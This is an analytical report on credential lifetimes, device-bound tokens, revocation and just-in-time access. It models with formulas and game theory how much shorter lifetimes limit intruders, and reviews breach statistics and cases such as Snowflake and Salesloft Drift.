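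To spare users from logging in every 15 minutes, the application also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the issuer to obtain new short-lived tokens. The short life of those tokens is somewhat misleading, because refresh tokens often last for days or weeks, and a thief who steals one can keep obtaining new short-lived tokens.

Issuers can reduce this danger by making each refresh token work only once. Every time the application uses one, the issuer sends a replacement. If a used token turns up again, two parties probably hold copies, so the issuer can cancel the whole series and make Marta log in again. But this reveals the theft only after both parties have tried to refresh. If Marta is away for two weeks with her computer off, the thief can keep refreshing the whole time without being detected.

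Programs, servers and automated jobs also need to prove what they are. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each one a "workload identity" in the form of a certificate or a signed web token. SPIRE, the software that usually issues these identities, first examines the program and the machine it runs on. The lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes that Avirneni gives applies to the tokens. Software handles the renewals, so nobody has to log in again.

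A SPIFFE identity does not grant access by itself. In *Decoupling Identity from Access*, Avirneni (2025) therefore adds a separate broker that checks the program's identity against the company's rules, which might include whether anyone approved this release. The broker issues a short-lived credential for the database or cloud account only if the check passes. Without the broker, a company can easily end up with identities that expire every few minutes but are permanently mapped to the same powerful role.

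### Letting a credential expire or cancelling it

Suppose Marta leaves her laptop on a train at 11:00, with six hours left on her SSH certificate. The company can revoke the certificate by adding its serial number to a revocation list, but the list has to reach all 200 servers. A server with a broken update job will keep accepting the certificate, and probably nobody will notice, because a revoked certificate that is missing from the server's list looks the same as a valid one. If a server cannot fetch the list, the company must either let it accept certificates without an up-to-date check or lock everyone out.

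Expiry avoids these problems because the certificate contains its own end date, covered by the CA's signature. The server needs only a roughly accurate clock to check it. The certificate stops working even if nobody reports the lost laptop to the server or the CA, which is useful because many thefts go unnoticed.

Builders of these systems seem to regard revocation as a chore. Miller's draft defines no mechanism for it, but recommends that every implementation have one and suggests a plain list of serial numbers as the simplest. Facebook advises keeping track of every certificate issued. If a company doesn't know how to revoke a compromised certificate, its last resort is to replace the CA's key, which invalidates everyone else's certificates too.

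For release pipelines, Avirneni proposes refusing to renew tokens instead of revoking them. If a manager withdraws approval for a release two minutes after the job receives its 15-minute token, the broker issues no further token, but the job keeps its full access for the remaining 13 minutes. In the preprint, Avirneni lists "fine-grained revocation of active credentials" among the design's benefits. This overstates what the design does, because the mechanism described doesn't affect tokens already in use, as Avirneni acknowledges elsewhere in the preprint.

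An intruder can do a lot in 13 minutes, and much more in the six hours left on Marta's certificate. When a server can check a credential without contacting another system, nobody can cancel that credential early. Cutting off access urgently therefore requires either a revocation list or a live check, in which the server queries a central system to confirm that the credential is still valid. The random-string tokens that *NEBULA* describes get a live check on every request, because they mean nothing until the server looks them up, and deleting the record ends access at once. This requires a lookup each time and a central record that is always available. A company can compromise by relying on signature and date for ordinary requests and using the live check only for dangerous ones. For SSH, it must also close any sessions already open, as the Netflix example shows.

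Shortening the lifetime reduces the need for urgent cut-offs but puts more weight on the issuer. Over an eight-hour day, a 15-minute token needs 32 issues where an eight-hour certificate needs one. The bigger difference appears when the issuer fails for an hour. If eight-hour certificates expire evenly through the day, about an eighth of users lose access during the outage. With 15-minute tokens, everyone has lost it after a quarter of an hour. (How much an intruder loses from a shorter lifetime is the subject of the next section.)

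### Tying a credential to a machine

Besides limiting how long a stolen credential works, a system can limit where it works by binding it to a private key. Marta's SSH certificate already has some of this protection, since a thief would also need her private key. But that key is normally a file, so malicious software on her laptop can copy both. It is safer to keep the private key in a security chip or USB security key, which makes signatures internally and never releases the private key.

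Most web logins have no binding of any kind. After Marta logs in to a website, it gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with each request to keep her logged in. The cookie is a bearer token, and because the site issues it after she has passed every check, a thief who copies it needs neither her password nor her phone. Helme (2026) argues in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that this can make a stolen cookie far more powerful than a stolen password. Criminals sell software that collects these cookies. In their announcement *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) concede that no operating system can reliably prevent such theft with software alone. Their approach instead makes a stolen cookie useless on other devices.

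One way to bind a token to a key is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, and normally only the website has to present a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of that certificate into the token. A server then accepts the token only over a connection that uses the certificate's key. This works well between a company's own servers, but someone has to supply every client with a certificate and renew it.

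DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, adds a signature to each request instead. The client signs the type of request, the address it is going to, a unique number and the time. The server checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token. An eavesdropper who copies the token cannot sign a new request, and the unique number and time let the server reject a copy of an old one. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) uses DPoP to control who may join a shared training session for a machine learning model. If a request has contents, the client also signs a digest of them so that an intermediary can't swap them. DPoP does not require the key to be in hardware, and malicious software can take a key stored in a file along with the token.

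Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google developed with input from Microsoft, adapts the idea to browsers and works in the background. When Marta logs in, the website asks her browser to bind the session. The browser has the computer's security chip generate a key pair, signs a challenge from the site and returns the public key. The site then issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. Each time the cookie expires, the browser must sign a new challenge from the site to get another.

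DBSC ties cookie renewal to a key on the device, but each cookie is still a bearer token. A stolen cookie works on the thief's machine until it expires a few minutes later. The demonstration site described in Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev* uses three-minute cookies because shorter lifetimes ran into limits on how often the chip would sign. The server also gets no proof that the key is stored in a chip. It receives only a public key and a valid signature, so it has to trust the browser about where the key is kept.

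None of these methods prevents an intruder from using the credential on Marta's own computer. The key cannot leave the chip, but the chip will sign for any software that has permission to use it, and an intruder who controls the machine can also work through the browser that is already logged in. A security key that requires a touch for each signature helps a little. Miller's format supports this for SSH and requires a touch by default, although the key types are not yet standardized. The touch would stop an intruder from opening a new SSH connection while Marta is at lunch, but not from using one she opened before she left.

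### How common binding is in 2026

Binding for browser sessions is new and depends heavily on Chrome. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) became publicly available in Chrome for Windows in the spring of 2026. (The version was 146 according to Google's security blog, but 145 according to Rubery in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*.) On 28 May it became the default for business customers using Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026). The Mac rollout has been slower. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that the feature was switched off in his browser because Google had put it in a comparison group.

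Helme reports that Firefox and Safari don't support DBSC and that only Chrome does. The claim about Chrome may be out of date, since Microsoft lists DBSC as a feature of Edge, which shares most of its code with Chrome. In a browser without support, the site falls back to an ordinary cookie. This makes DBSC safe to switch on, but leaves users of those browsers without its protection.

Websites must also add the steps that register a key and renew a cookie, and few seem to have done so. Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) believes this makes it one of the first live deployments outside Google. Vercel, a large web hosting platform, was still rolling it out gradually in early November, partly because connections with other applications needed special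 handling, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026).

Google's deployment is the main evidence that binding works at scale. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions, but they give no figure and don't explain how they measured it. The comparison group that Helme found by chance suggests that Google could eventually publish firmer evidence.

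Administrators do much of their work from a command line, where DBSC does not apply. Vercel plans to use DPoP there but had not shipped it as of November.

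## How much does a shorter lifetime take from an intruder?

Because few credentials are bound to a device yet, most stolen ones work on the thief's own machine until they expire. How much a shorter lifetime limits the thief depends mainly on how soon he uses them, and security companies have measured some of the delays between theft and use.

### The life left in a stolen credential

Suppose a credential has a lifetime L, and an intruder steals it at a random moment in that lifetime. On average, half its life remains. If he first uses it after a delay t, he fails whenever he stole it during the last t of its life. The chance that it still works is therefore

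1 − t/L, or zero if t is longer than L.

With a delay of 30 minutes, the results for three common lifetimes are:

| Credential | Chance that it still works | Average time the thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 99.98% | 45 days |
| 8-hour certificate | 93.75% | 3.5 hours |
| 15-minute token | 0% | none |

The last column gives the thief's average access, (L − t)²/2L, over all thefts, including those where the credential expires before he tries it. Replacing a 90-day key with an 8-hour certificate hardly affects whether he gets in, but it cuts his average access from 45 days to 3.5 hours. An intruder who wants to read the executives' email for a month loses almost all of that access, while one who wants a single file is barely hindered.

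A shorter lifetime helps the defender more when there is a longer delay between the theft of a credential and its use. If the thief sells the credential and the buyer tries it a day after the theft, an 8-hour certificate will always have expired, but a 90-day key will still work 98.9% of the time.

The assumption that theft happens at a random moment does not always hold. Malicious software on Marta's laptop could copy each certificate at 9:00, as soon as the CA issues it, and get the full eight hours. A credential in an old backup, in contrast, has probably expired already. L must also be the lifetime of the longest-lived credential the thief obtains. If he takes a 30-day refresh token along with a 15-minute token, L is 30 days.

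### How soon thieves use an exposed key

Researchers measure the delay between a key's exposure and its first use by leaving working AWS keys in public places, often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and logging every attempt to use them. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports the shortest delay. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by the company Cybenari in which someone found and used a token within 127 seconds. In Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the first attempts came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

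In a more recent test, *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live key in each of 75 private code repositories and made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. It reports that a newly public repository goes unnoticed for about six minutes.

For each of these delays, the formula gives the chance that a credential exposed at a random moment in its life would still work. The four-minute certificate comes from Netflix's example.

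| Delay before first use | 4-minute certificate | 15-minute token | 8-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (Comparitech) | 75% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 127 seconds (ThreatDown) | 47% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 6 minutes (Codatus) | 0% | 60% | 99% |
| 17 minutes (Entro Security) | 0% | 0% | 96% |

An 8-hour certificate gives almost no protection against any of these thieves, and how much a 15-minute token helps depends heavily on which test is most typical. The shortest delays may overstate the danger. When an author at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys to GitHub, attempts to use them began within minutes, but almost all came from a single company. Keys he left elsewhere went untested for days.

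Owners are much slower to deal with exposed credentials than thieves are to use them. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced working credentials that websites had exposed by accident, using nine snapshots of the web, and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average. The number still active fell by only 10% in the first month. A key that expired after 90 days would have been useless for at least nine of those 12 months, even if its owner never noticed the mistake. This is probably the strongest argument for expiry, because it holds even if expiry can't stop a thief who arrives within minutes.

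### An intruder who is already inside

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system he accesses to another. For criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Breakout time indicates how quickly a defender must respond, but it does not show that any particular token lifetime is short enough. The average is 29 minutes, but the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, after which a 15-minute token would still work 97% of the time. More importantly, an intruder who needs 29 minutes does not have to rely on a token he stole when he arrived. He can steal a new one in the 28th minute and use it immediately.

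The formula better fits the time between one criminal group's break-in and another's arrival, at least where the first group passes on a stolen credential. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then hand over their access to others, who may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual summary of investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). In at least half of the 2022 cases, an 8-hour certificate stolen at the start would have expired before the hand-off. After 22 seconds, even a 15-minute token would work about 98% of the time.

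The drop happened partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection, so the second group doesn't need to log in with a stolen credential. Elsewhere, Mandiant says more cautiously that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds.

### Temporary rights and the intruder who waits

Temporary rights can limit an intruder even when his credential still works. Suppose 50 engineers at a company have standing rights, for a total of 50 × 168 = 8,400 person-hours a week. If each engineer instead receives two 2-hour grants a week, the total falls by 97.6%, to 200 person-hours. An intruder who tries one engineer's stolen password at a random moment, and can't request a grant himself, has a 2.4% chance of finding her rights active.

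An intruder who is already on the engineer's laptop can wait for her next grant. If her grants are evenly spaced, one begins every 3.5 days, so his mean wait is 1.75 days. If they always begin on Monday and Wednesday, the mean rises to about 2.1 days, because he is more likely to arrive during the longer gap. If he controls all 50 laptops, he barely has to wait, because with grants at random times, at least one engineer has active rights about 70% of the time.

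How much an intruder loses by waiting for a grant depends on how quickly the defender tends to find intruders. Kutscher reports a median "dwell time", the time an intruder spends inside before being detected, of 14 days for all incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 122 days for espionage. An intruder who stays on one engineer's laptop for 14 days sees about four grants, or eight hours of active rights, while a spy who stays 122 days sees about 35 grants, or 70 hours.

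These medians also give a rough price for the wait. If the chance of detection is the same every day, an intruder with a median of 14 days has about an 8% chance of being caught during a wait of 1.75 days. For the spy, the chance is about 1%. (Real detection is less regular, partly because ransomware announces itself.)

Temporary rights therefore help most against thieves who use stolen credentials elsewhere or later, and against intruders in a hurry. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a criminal group that began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A wait of nearly two days would have disrupted that plan, though such a group could learn to wait.

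### FlipIt, a game of takeover and reset

An intruder who loses access can also break in again, so a defender wants to know when that stops being worthwhile for the intruder. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a paper from RSA Laboratories and MIT, models this as a game between an attacker and a defender competing for one resource, such as a password, a key or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty for moves over time.

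In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals but neither knows the other's timing. Let the defender reset the resource every d days, and let k be the attacker's cost per takeover, measured in days of control. If k is 2, a takeover costs him as much as two days of control are worth. His takeover falls at a random point between two resets, so he keeps control for d/2 days on average. His profit per takeover is

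d/2 − k.

This is negative whenever d is less than 2k. Attacking more than once between resets doesn't help, because each extra takeover costs the same but adds less time in control. Resetting more often than once every 2k therefore makes the attack unprofitable, so a rational attacker gives up.

If k is two days, the threshold is four days. If the defender resets every ten days, each takeover gives the attacker five days of control for effort worth two days. If she resets every three days, he gets a day and a half, a net loss of half a day. An 8-hour certificate would give him four hours of control for the same effort.

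The threshold is lower if the attacker knows the schedule. He can then strike just after each reset and keep control for the whole interval, so the defender has to reset at intervals shorter than k. With k still at two days, a reset every three days no longer deters him, because he gains three days of control and needs only two to justify the attack. This is the safer threshold for certificates, since anyone who copies Marta's certificate can read its start and end times.

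If the defender can't reset that fast, van Dijk and colleagues recommend randomizing the intervals so that the time of the last reset does not help the attacker predict the next one. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, uses this reasoning to argue against the common rule that employees change their passwords every 90 days, because an attacker can learn the schedule and steal each new password soon after the change. But in a related game, analyzed in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), regular resets are a best response to an attacker who moves at random intervals. In that game, the attacker can observe everything the defender does, and both have limited resources.

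### What a reset costs the defender

Resets also burden the defender, and inventing and memorizing a new password is much more work for a person than fetching a new certificate is for a program. In an example with company email accounts, Bowers and colleagues estimate that a password reset costs $17, based on the cost of a help-desk call, and assume that control of an account is worth $2 a day to either side. Stolen email passwords sold for between $4 and $30 in 2008.

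If each theft costs the attacker $20, the defender's best random schedule averages ten days between resets, and the attacker gives up. At $4, the best schedule averages 289 days, and the attacker makes about $1.77 a day after costs. When theft is cheap and resets are expensive, the defender's best choice in the model is to leave the attacker in control most of the time. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but they show why automation matters so much. If a reset costs almost nothing, the defender can afford one every few hours.

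In a second example from Bowers and colleagues, a company has 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. Stealing them all costs an attacker $10,000, and each key is worth $4 a year to him, so he needs to control them for three months to recover his costs. The company has to replace its keys more often than every three months if he knows the replacement schedule, but every six months is enough if he doesn't.

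The threshold depends heavily on the value of the target. An attacker who knew the schedule would recover his costs in about 22 hours if each key were worth $400 a year to him instead of $4. A company that chose a lifetime to suit ordinary documents would therefore leave its most valuable secrets unprotected.

### Where real break-ins differ from the game

In the game FlipIt, a reset always evicts the attacker. When van Dijk and colleagues apply it to a whole network, a reset means measures such as patching every machine, changing every password and reinstalling all critical servers. The expiry of Marta's certificate at 17:00 does none of this, so an intruder still on her laptop can take her next certificate. Even a thorough clean-up can fail. Kutscher describes a backdoor on network equipment that routinely survives standard clean-ups and restarts, with dwell times of nearly 400 days.

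The basic game also has only one resource. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends it to several, because attackers usually have more than one possible target. If an intruder controls ten laptops, a company that cleans them one at a time may never evict him, since he can retake each one from the other nine.

The effort an attack takes also varies. The first takeover may require weeks of preparation, and the next only rerunning the same program. If k falls from two days to ten minutes, the threshold for an attacker who doesn't know the schedule falls from four days to 20 minutes. An 8-hour certificate that made the first attack unprofitable would not deter the second.

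Detection has the opposite effect, so a defender who watches closely may get the same deterrence from longer lifetimes. In the example with 10,000 keys, Bowers and colleagues also consider a cloud provider that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one key, and they assume that a thief who is noticed gains nothing. The company could then replace its keys every 248 days instead of every three months.

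The assumption that value accrues with time in control is the one that fits data theft worst. Van Dijk and colleagues apply their network version to attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". An intruder who copies a customer database or a model's weights gets most of the value from the first complete copy. The defender's threshold of 2k doesn't deter him, because he compares the cost of one takeover with the value of the whole file.

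If copying takes c hours and requires a valid credential throughout, such a thief's chance of finishing before the credential expires is 1 − (t + c)/L. With a 30-minute delay and two hours of copying, an 8-hour certificate lasts long enough 69% of the time. A 15-minute token never lasts long enough unless he can renew it. If the server checks the credential only at login, as in Netflix's case, c drops out of the formula.

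### What automated attackers change

Automation lowers both t and k. A program can try a stolen token within seconds and repeat a successful attack with little effort. It can also wait on a laptop for 1.75 days without the attacker monitoring it, then act in the first second of a grant, so waiting has little downside for the attacker beyond the risk of detection.

Automation lets an intruder do more with a short-lived credential. CrowdStrike reports that one campaign of "LLMjacking", the use of stolen access to run AI models at the victim's expense, made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, an intruder with 7.5 minutes left on a 15-minute token could make about 750,000. Limiting the number of requests per token would restrict the intruder much more than cutting the token's lifetime to ten minutes.

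CrowdStrike's latest counts include automated attacks for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, so an increase over those editions may partly reflect the new method. Kutscher is cautious about how much of the recent change is due to AI, writing that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures.

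Defenders can't keep shortening credential lifetimes to keep up with intruders. To be sure of stopping a 27-second breakout with expiry alone, a company would need credentials that last less than 27 seconds. Each user would need more than 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day, and a half-minute outage at the issuer would lock everyone out.

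## Have these practices limited credential theft and lateral movement in practice?

In theory, replacing a 90-day key with an 8-hour certificate cuts a thief's average access from weeks to hours, but it is much harder to find out whether real intruders have lost that much access. Good evidence shows that stolen credentials and excessive rights contribute to many breaches. The evidence that temporary access has prevented breaches is weaker. Most of the evidence for prevention is statistics on attacks that succeeded, reconstructions of well-known breaches, and engineers' judgments about what each control should do.

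### How intruders first get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and counts a case as a breach only if someone unauthorized definitely obtained data. Kutscher covers Mandiant's own investigations in 2025. The two sources have very similar findings on exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder in without a valid login.

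| First way in | Verizon | Kutscher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |

Verizon's percentages leave out breaches that began with an accident or with people misusing their own access, and Kutscher's leave out cases where investigators never established how the intruder got in.

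Vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as a way into systems for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In Mandiant's investigations, vulnerabilities have been the most common way in for six years. Temporary access does nothing against this kind of entry, because an intruder who breaks into a web server through a flaw starts with the rights of the server's own program, whether or not an employee's certificate has expired.

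The share of intrusions that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% in Verizon's data and from 16% to 9% in Mandiant's. There are explanations other than short-lived credentials for the drop. Verizon added a category this year for "pretexting", in which someone invents a story to win a victim's trust. Some cases that would previously have counted as credential abuse now fall under it. Without the new category, Verizon's figure would have been 16%.

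The share of breaches that begin with stolen credentials can also fall because other kinds of breach increase. Suppose that last year's 100 breaches included 22 that began with stolen credentials and 20 that began with exploits. If 16 more exploits occurred this year and nothing else changed, exploits would rise to 31% and credentials would fall to 19%, even though just as many breaches began with stolen credentials. That three-point fall is half of the drop from 22% to 16%. Verizon also began collecting more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have changed the mix of cases.

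### What intruders use once they are inside

Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon analyzed but appeared at some point in 39%, more than any other method. In about two thirds of the breaches that involved it, the intruder began some other way and used a credential afterwards. Sometimes the intruder used it only moments later, as when a caller tricks an employee into giving up her password and then logs in with it. The 39% therefore includes some first logins as well as lateral movement.

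The 39% figure is also not the share of breaches that temporary access could have stopped. It combines ordinary users' passwords with administrators' passwords, and credentials that had worked for years with ones issued that morning. But it leaves out insiders who misuse their own access, whom just-in-time grants also restrict.

According to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), 83% of privilege escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains more rights than he started with, did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. CIS, which publishes recommended security settings, blames misconfiguration, excessive permissions and credential abuse. Just-in-time grants deal directly with excessive permissions. They do less about misconfiguration, and a badly configured grant system adds to it. For example, if an administrator accidentally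 lets every employee activate a powerful role without approval, an intruder who takes over any employee's account can temporarily get that role's rights.

Organizations are slow to fix vulnerabilities, so the rise in their exploitation strengthens the case for limiting what intruders can do once inside. Verizon studied vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be under attack. In 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of those they had, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. After four weeks, 35% were still open. A company that takes six weeks to patch a server should probably assume that an intruder will get in, and consider what rights and credentials the intruder would find there.

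Stolen credentials are a more common way into cloud services, which usually accept logins over the internet, than into systems in general. HaystackID's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand-Off*, an article on Mandiant's findings, reports that intruders used stolen credentials to get in in 16% of cloud compromises and 9% of all Mandiant's cases. They came through a third party, such as a software supplier, in 17% of cloud cases and 5% of all cases.

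### How long thieves had the credentials

The tests of how soon thieves use stolen credentials covered only keys posted in public. Many passwords are instead stolen by infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies from an infected computer. A criminal may sell the collection, and the buyer may not try a particular company's credentials for months.

According to figures from Verizon's report cited by Descope, a company that sells login software, 73% of the ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak within the year. Among those, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack, and the rest had it earlier. A leaked 90-day key would therefore have expired before the attack in at least half of these cases, even if it was new when it leaked. An 8-hour certificate would have expired in all of them except where the attack followed within hours.

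The figures don't establish that the intruder used the leaked credential. Leaks are very common, with a median of seven in the year at small organizations and around 20 at large ones. If an organization has seven leaks at random times in a year, the chance of at least one in any given 95-day period is 88%, whether or not anyone attacks it. A leak shortly before a ransomware attack is therefore weak evidence that the leak caused the attack.

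Descope recommends that the tokens connecting applications expire but, citing NIST, advises against arbitrary password resets. The advice is consistent, because resets burden people far more than programs. But it leaves a gap, because an infostealer can collect both the token and the password, and the password never expires.

### Snowflake: stolen passwords that still worked

In 2024 intruders logged in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, and took terabytes of data. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) traces the logins to credentials that infostealers had collected. The affected accounts did not require a second proof of identity, and their existing permissions were enough to copy the data, so the intruders didn't need to acquire more.

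Expiry would have helped to the extent that the stolen credentials were old. If customers had signed in with credentials that lasted eight hours, anything an infostealer had collected a month earlier would have been useless. But if the system that issued those credentials had accepted a password alone, the thief could have used a stolen password to get a fresh credential. Requiring a second proof of identity would have blocked the stolen passwords whatever their age, and it is a more basic measure than expiry or just-in-time access.

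Just-in-time grants would have helped less here than they would for Marta, who needs administrator rights for only three hours a week. An analyst may query the company's data all day. Limiting the analyst's access to 9:00 to 17:00 on five days a week removes 76% of the hours when it could be used. An intruder with her password can still log in at 10:00 on a Tuesday, because the grant works for whoever is using her account. To stop him, the company would have to tie the grant to her device or session, or limit it to less data.

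Bistolfi and colleagues favor limiting the data because, they observe, most queries need only recent records, one customer's account or a few columns. In their design, the analyst first gets a "data contract" stating which data she may use, for how long and for what purpose. The system copies that data into an isolated "enclave" and disconnects it from the main database before letting her query the copy. An intruder who takes over her session finds a small extract that will soon disappear.

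The idea makes sense for support staff looking up single customers. It helps less with an analyst studying why customers leave, who may need every customer's record. Someone also has to write the contracts, and a busy company may write broad ones, as it does with roles. Bistolfi and Georgescu work for AlienGiraffe, which promotes this approach, and Hodson advises the company. They argue in their paper that the design would have contained the Snowflake breach, but they report no test of it.

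Account protection has improved somewhat since the breach. Verizon found that 14% of organizations had an administrator account on Snowflake without multifactor authentication, compared with 37% on cloud services that rent out computing infrastructure. It infers that most Snowflake customers learned from the breach. Descope adds that Snowflake has been phasing out logins with a single proof of identity since late 2024, so some customers may have had little choice. These figures don't measure how many intruders multifactor authentication has stopped.

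### Salesloft Drift: one supplier with many customers' tokens

The Salesloft Drift breaches of 2025 involved credentials held by software rather than by people. Drift is an application that companies connect to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one application reach data in another without knowing the user's password. Drift held a token for each customer's Salesforce account. Verizon, relying on public accounts, reports that intruders obtained these tokens, or the keys to create them, and used them to take data from Salesforce. The security vendor Nudge Security puts the number of victims in the hundreds.

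Short token lifetimes would have done little on the day of the theft. An application that serves 500 companies around the clock needs 500 working tokens at every moment, even if each lasts only 15 minutes, and an intruder who gets into the token store can take them all. The lifetime determines how long the intruder can use the tokens after losing access to the store.

Even this benefit disappears if the intruder can make new tokens. With only a 15-minute token, he would have had to copy what he wanted in that time or go back to the supplier for another. If he had a way to create tokens, such as a stolen refresh token, he could have carried on until somebody cancelled it. Single-use refresh tokens might have exposed the theft the next time Drift tried to refresh.

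Binding the tokens to a private key would have been a stronger defense, provided that Drift stored the key separately. If both were on the same servers, the intruder could have taken both. A key in a security chip would at least have forced the intruder to work through Drift's own machines, where they would have been easier to notice and remove.

A person can hardly give just-in-time approval to an application that works all night. The customers could instead have given Drift access to less data. A tool that needs names and email addresses can work without access to every support case and contract, and a narrow permission limits the loss however long the token lasts.

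Verizon attributes "a good number" of the prominent cloud incidents of 2025 that involved third parties to missing multifactor authentication, poor rotation of credentials (replacing them and canceling the old ones) or a failure to enforce least privilege, though it acknowledges that the victims of such breaches appear at first to have had no way to prevent them. Descope presents this as a diagnosis of the Salesloft Drift breach in particular, but Verizon doesn't assign a cause to each incident.

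In a similar theft, according to Nudge Security, an intruder got into Vercel, the web hosting company, with a stolen token for an application called Context.ai, which a single Vercel employee had authorized. A company could make such authorizations lapse after 30 days unless the employee renews them. Tokens for applications the employee tried once and forgot would then expire, but a token for an application used every week could still be stolen.

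Automatic expiry has a further advantage, which is that nobody has to decide that a right is excessive before it goes away. Third parties took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud systems, compared with about a month for half of the problems with multifactor authentication. Verizon suggests that the reason is partly the difficulty of the question. Everyone can tell whether an account requires a second proof of identity, but cloud services have so many fine-grained permissions that a busy administrator can seldom judge which ones a colleague really needs. If the permission ends on Friday unless she asks for it again, the administrator doesn't have to judge. (The eight-month figure comes from a fairly small dataset of 354.)

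### Rights that nobody remembered

The accounts and tokens in the Snowflake and Drift breaches were in use, but the breach of Microsoft's corporate email began with an account that nobody needed much. Bistolfi and colleagues write that Russian hackers took over an account in an old test environment, separate from the systems Microsoft ran its business on. The account had standing access to an application with elevated permissions. The intruders used this access to create more applications and then read corporate mailboxes.

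This comes close to the situation that zero standing privileges should prevent. If the rights had existed only during tests, the account would have given the hackers no access when they found it. Microsoft makes a product for this purpose, Privileged Identity Management, but it is hard to find every standing right, including those that belong to applications and those in forgotten environments. A program that converts administrators' accounts one team at a time may reach an old test environment last, because no team is using it.

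The paper's other examples need more caution. At Retool, a software company, attackers tricked one employee and were then able to change customers' data. Bistolfi and colleagues blame the excessive standing privileges of the account involved. Requiring a colleague's approval might have helped, but someone who can talk an employee into handing over access might also talk her into requesting a grant, or talk the colleague into approving it. Kutscher describes a group that phones help desks, pretends to be an employee and asks them to reset her password and multifactor authentication. Short-lived credentials offer little protection if that reset lets the caller obtain new ones.

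Bistolfi and colleagues argue that temporary access to the "hot wallets" of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would have severely hindered the thieves. A hot wallet stays connected to the internet so that the exchange can pay customers at any hour, which means its software needs access at any hour too. FTX could have made its employees' access temporary and limited how much the software could pay out in a day, but it could not have removed the software's access without closing the wallet.

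Such case studies help explain how a breach unfolded, but they tend to favor whatever control the author has in mind. An author who sets out to show the danger of standing permissions will pick breached organizations that had them, but almost every large organization does. Each breach also involved several failures, and fixing any one of them might have stopped it. Snowflake's customers could have prevented many of the logins with multifactor authentication, without removing any standing permissions.

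### Hypotheses about what each control does

Official guidance on security controls often relies on the same kind of reasoning. The most systematic example comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government and maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021), sponsored by NIST, assesses what effect NIST's resiliency controls could have on each technique in the catalogue. The controls come from SP 800-160 Volume 2, which includes non-persistence and dynamic privileges.

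They describe the effects in a fixed vocabulary. At the top level, a control can redirect, preclude, impede, limit or expose what an adversary does. The level below has narrower effects, such as "delay" and "shorten". For example, they list NIST's controls for dynamic privileges and dynamic accounts, AC-2(6) and AC-2(8), among those that could shorten the harm from an attack that disrupts systems or destroys data.

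The attack techniques in Bodeau and colleagues' mapping come from observation, but the effects of the controls come from engineering analysis. The researchers call these effects "testable hypotheses" and warn that requiring a control does not guarantee any effect on an adversary. The result depends on how the organization specifies, builds and uses the control. They also admit that the mapping is somewhat subjective, and they consider only direct effects.

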